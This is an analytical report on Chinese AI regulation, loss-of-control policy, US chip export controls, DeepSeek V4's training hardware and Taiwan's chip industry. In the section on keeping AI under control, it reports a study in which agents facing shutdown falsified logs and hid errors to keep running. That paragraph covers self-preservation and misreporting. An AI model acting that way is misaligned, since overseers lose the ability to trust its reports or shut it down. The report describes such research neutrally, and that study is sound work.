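| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force since 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that imitates people and interacts emotionally | Only "continuous emotional interaction"; tutoring and office tools exempt |
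| User threatens suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation | Provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Settings for children | One "minor mode" | Different modes for different ages |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |

The regulator dropped the demand that would have needed the most company staff and tightened protection for children. This fits Tobin and Wu's account of a government that wants the industry to grow under supervision, and suggests companies have some influence over the details. In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported stricter enforcement, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

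### Keeping AI under human control

Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on a speech by Xi Jinping, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. *Loss of control* is a separate danger, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The 2023 test offers little protection against this, because a model could give the approved answer to every political question and still deceive its operators.

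A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile studied such behaviour by giving ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. Eight misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Agents that detected a risk of being shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Because the models could not succeed honestly, the misbehaviour rates do not show how often they would misbehave in ordinary use.

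Tobin and Wu's article, as TelecomLive's *Move fast, but obey the rules* shows, opens with Xi's January 2026 warning that China must not let the new technology "spiral out of control". In context, the warning seems to be about AI. But Arcesati says Xi gave it in a discussion of future technologies in general. She says his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically was in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes him there as calling for "measures to forestall loss of control".

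Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern about systems with the wrong goals. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but real shift. She thinks officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether they are motivated by fear of the technology or a wish to be accepted as a global leader, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves.

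Expert bodies close to the government have also paid more attention to the problem. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China said a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but had ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. AI Safety in China later reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026.

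The clearest official warning is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in September under the internet regulator's guidance. The preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The framework also makes innovation and development the "first priority". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous edition was not binding but could indicate which standards and regulations would follow.

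So far China has put its political and consumer demands into binding rules and dealt with loss of control over AI mostly through guidance, research and tests. A partial exception is an April 2026 regulation that requires companies and universities to have an ethics committee review AI projects before they begin, with a further expert review for some high-risk work. How much this will restrain a company like DeepSeek depends on standards that officials have yet to write. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

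More rules may follow. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported that officials described plans in November for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but gave no date for them.

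## Chips, export controls and Taiwan

The Chinese state can pay for power stations and cheap offices, but China's AI companies also need advanced chips, and the best ones are American designs made in Taiwan. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. The dispute was at first about which chips Washington would let Nvidia sell, but since the summer of 2025 it has also been about which ones Beijing would let Chinese companies buy.

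### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, first restricted chips above a set level of performance and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with weaker designs for China, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. After BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia released the H20. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts".

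In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, and in July it let sales resume. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

That same April, Tobin covered a concession by Beijing, which exempted advanced chips from its own tariffs during a trade war. A tariff on those chips would have raised costs for the AI companies Beijing was trying to help.

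*China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026) describes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, signing autographs at a Beijing banquet in July 2025 after bringing news of the H20 chip's return to China. Beijing then opened a security investigation into the chip, which in effect banned its import.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China. Tobin reported that month that some Biden-era officials thought Nvidia's chips could help meet the needs of China's AI companies while Chinese chipmakers improved their own supply and performance. On that view, the sales would not keep China dependent on Nvidia.

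BIS changed its policy in January 2026 to review applications case by case. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips had to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff on them.

In July, Li (2026) called deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing admitted the first chips in August, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia was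 still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China a week later.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

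These figures are hard to reconcile. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales for that quarter. H200 sales to China were at a halt in December 2026, a year after Trump allowed them.

### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Huawei chips?

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026, and Tobin opened *China seeks AI independence, weakening Trump's leverage* with that release. She wrote that, for the first time, DeepSeek had said a new model was optimised to run on Huawei's chips, and called this a "small but meaningful break" from American technology. The Times published the article on 12 May, according to CSET (2026), a Georgetown University research centre whose analyst Jacob Feldgoise contributed to it.

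Running a model on Huawei's chips is inference, which is separate from training it. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) went further and reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), supports Tobin's wording. The company wrote that it had validated one technique on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. V4, like V3, is a mixture of experts, and its experts are spread over many chips that must keep exchanging data. The technique splits the experts into small groups and starts computing on one group while data for the next is still in transit. It made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delays matter most, such as in generating the practice answers a model learns from during reinforcement learning. The published version of the code is written for CUDA, Nvidia's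 programming system.

The account of V4's main training run gives the number of tokens, the batch sizes and the learning rates but does not name a chip. For V3, DeepSeek named the H800 and reported the hours of chip time. Other passages about V4 point to Nvidia. To make training runs exactly repeatable, the engineers rewrote the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and gave each "SM" (streaming multiprocessor, a processing unit inside an Nvidia chip) its own memory buffer. The backward pass happens only in training, so DeepSeek wrote at least some of its training software for Nvidia hardware.

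An unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, though Reuters could not learn how the official knew. *Part 2*, from the newsletter AI Proem, reports that Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, and that DeepSeek did not disclose what it used. DeepSeek most likely trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and prepared it to run on Huawei's as well. Huawei's claim about V4-Flash may be true, but DeepSeek's report does not support Fortune's broader statement.

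A research group that includes Huawei later post-trained V4-Pro, the larger model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training had taken only a tiny share of V3's chip-hours. The experiment is good evidence that Ascend chips can handle training work on a very large model, but not that DeepSeek used them to train V4 originally.

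The distinction matters because American controls are meant mainly to slow training. If DeepSeek had trained V4 entirely on Ascend chips, Washington could do little to delay its next model by withholding Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek uses Ascend chips only to run V4, it has a cheaper and safer way to serve its users but still needs American chips to keep up.

Training a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro may not take very many H200s. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters active at one time multiplied by the number of training tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it would have taken about three times as much computation as V3. At V3's efficiency, 10,000 H200s could do that in roughly a month, not counting failed runs and experiments. The small batches of H200s that Beijing let in could therefore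 help considerably with training, but they would do little to help a company serve hundreds of millions of users.

### Ascend chips and SMIC's limits

According to the manufacturers' figures, Huawei's 910C is closer in raw speed to Nvidia's H200 than to the weakened H20, but it reads from memory more slowly than either.

| Chip | Calculations per second (16-bit, trillions) | Memory | Memory speed | Manufacturer |
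|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB a second | TSMC |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB a second | TSMC |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB a second | SMIC |

Memory speed matters a lot for inference because a chip has to reread large parts of the model for each new token. This helps explain why Chinese companies wanted the H20 even though it calculates slowly.

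Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking many chips together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix384 system. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the system generated 1,943 tokens a second per Ascend chip with DeepSeek's R1, compared with an average of 1,850 per H800 in DeepSeek's own service. The comparison favors Huawei because a controlled test is easier than live service, but the results are close enough to make Ascend a practical choice for inference.

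Software has been a bigger obstacle than the specifications suggest. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's CUDA, and other companies' chips have usually needed months of work before they could run a new model well. But TrendForce, which follows the chip industry, reported that Huawei's whole current Ascend range and chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company, could run both V4 models from the day of release. DeepSeek had helped by giving Huawei early access.

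Huawei's main weakness is the number of chips it can get. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) writes that the company will reportedly produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which together provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. American companies sell many more chips, and their newest ones are several times as fast as the H200.

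SMIC makes the Ascend processors and cannot easily make more. Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell them to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines that print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for extreme ultraviolet. SMIC has to split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, aligning each within a few nanometres of the last.

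Each additional exposure takes up time on a machine that SMIC may be unable to replace and adds another chance of error, so the factory produces fewer wafers and gets fewer working chips from each. This affects AI processors more than most chips because they are large, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Bresnick calls the process highly inefficient. He says China has made progress with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, but still relies on foreign companies for advanced printing machines.

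### Taiwan's place in the supply chain

Nvidia designs chips that TSMC manufactures. By some estimates, TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan*. Its headquarters and much of its production are in Taiwan, less than 100 miles from China. About 70 per cent of its revenue comes from the United States.

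TSMC's share gives the American controls much of their force. Washington applies its rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC cannot freely take Huawei's orders. Evasion has been a problem. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after finding that a chip made for that company matched one inside a Huawei Ascend processor. BIS has since required chip factories to do more of the checking, and they must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that a BIS rule in November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

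After its circuits are printed, an AI processor is of little use until it has gone through advanced packaging. In this step, a factory mounts the processor and its stacks of memory very close together on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. For years most of the packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so a chip printed in Arizona might still have to be shipped across the Pacific.

TSMC is moving some of both kinds of work abroad. It announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began high-volume production there in late 2024. Its plans for the state grew to six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, and it is also expanding in Japan and Germany. Wendell Huang, its chief financial officer, told NPR that customers wanted the Arizona factories and that Taiwan was short of land, water and power. The Biden administration also offered up to $6.6 billion in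 incentives for the Arizona factories, and Trump has pressed chip companies to manufacture in the United States.

The Taiwanese have long thought of their chip industry as a "silicon shield", believing that too many countries depend on it to let the island be attacked. Factories abroad weaken that protection slowly, since TSMC plans to keep some of its most advanced production and research in Taiwan. Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would also weaken it, because Beijing would have less to lose from a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories.

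### Does independence weaken Washington's leverage?

Tobin's May article connects DeepSeek's Huawei announcement to the trade talks that Trump was about to hold with Xi Jinping. The full argument is that American controls make Nvidia chips scarce in China, scarcity pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and Washington has less to bargain with when China depends less on American chips. The article's opening stresses the last step, saying that the announcement gave Beijing "fresh confidence". The earlier steps are clearer in the summary of her December article, which says that years of restrictions had driven China to make everything it needs for advanced AI.

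The controls created scarcity, but Chinese companies found ways around them. Bresnick describes widespread smuggling, and writes that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though it does not describe the signs. Beijing has also caused some of the scarcity since mid-2025. For example, 600,000 H200s stayed in Hong Kong even though they were licensed under American rules.

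Whether scarcity pushed China towards its own chips depends partly on whether "China" means the government or the companies. Bresnick argues that the government would have built a chip industry even without scarcity. It identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and has spent tens of billions of dollars on the problem. Huawei announced the Ascend line in 2018, four years before the American controls. Chinese leaders also know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a temporary relaxation of the controls gives them no reason to stop.

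This last point partly supports Tobin's account, since the controls led Beijing to expect a cut-off. They also brought customers to Huawei. Most Chinese technology companies were committed to Nvidia's software and had little commercial reason to leave it while they could buy the chips. Without the controls, China would probably still have made AI chips, but fewer companies would have bought them so soon.

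Beijing itself has since pushed companies to use Chinese chips. Bresnick reports that officials told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference. The officials were still considering H200s for advanced research. *The Inversion*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, puts Chinese chips at 41 per cent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025 and Nvidia at 55 per cent, down from a peak of about 95. These figures would not include computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

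China AI Dispatch called the Times's framing "accurate on the headline but incomplete in the mechanism". It argued that American leverage was already fading before anyone scheduled the summit, and that China's move to domestic chips was a choice. It cited the market shares, improved software support for Chinese chips and a doubling of China's chip exports to $31 billion in April. The export figure is weak evidence, because it covers all integrated circuits, including the older kinds that Chinese factories make well. The criticism is a little unfair on timing, because Tobin described the Huawei announcement as a milestone in a long-running effort. But it is right that the move was a choice, since scarcity alone cannot explain why Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

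Huang made the argument about Chinese independence for years, and Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake. Six days before DeepSeek's Huawei announcement, he warned that such a move would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. His remedy was to sell China more chips, but when Washington agreed, Beijing mostly refused them. Feldgoise, the CSET analyst, says China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

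Permission to buy H200s therefore gives Washington little bargaining power. It has more leverage when it controls access to what China cannot yet replace, such as chipmaking equipment and the newest Nvidia chips abroad. Beijing also has leverage. Bresnick says its controls on rare earths, minerals used in many advanced products, frightened the Trump administration into softening its technology policy.

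In November 2026 BIS announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls by remotely using restricted chips in overseas data centres (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200s would reach it. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

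The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. The estimate may include sales unrelated to China, but it is several times what Nvidia would earn from a year of H200 sales at the October quarter's rate. This suggests that Chinese companies were getting much more American computing power abroad than at home. Data centres that already serve them have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.
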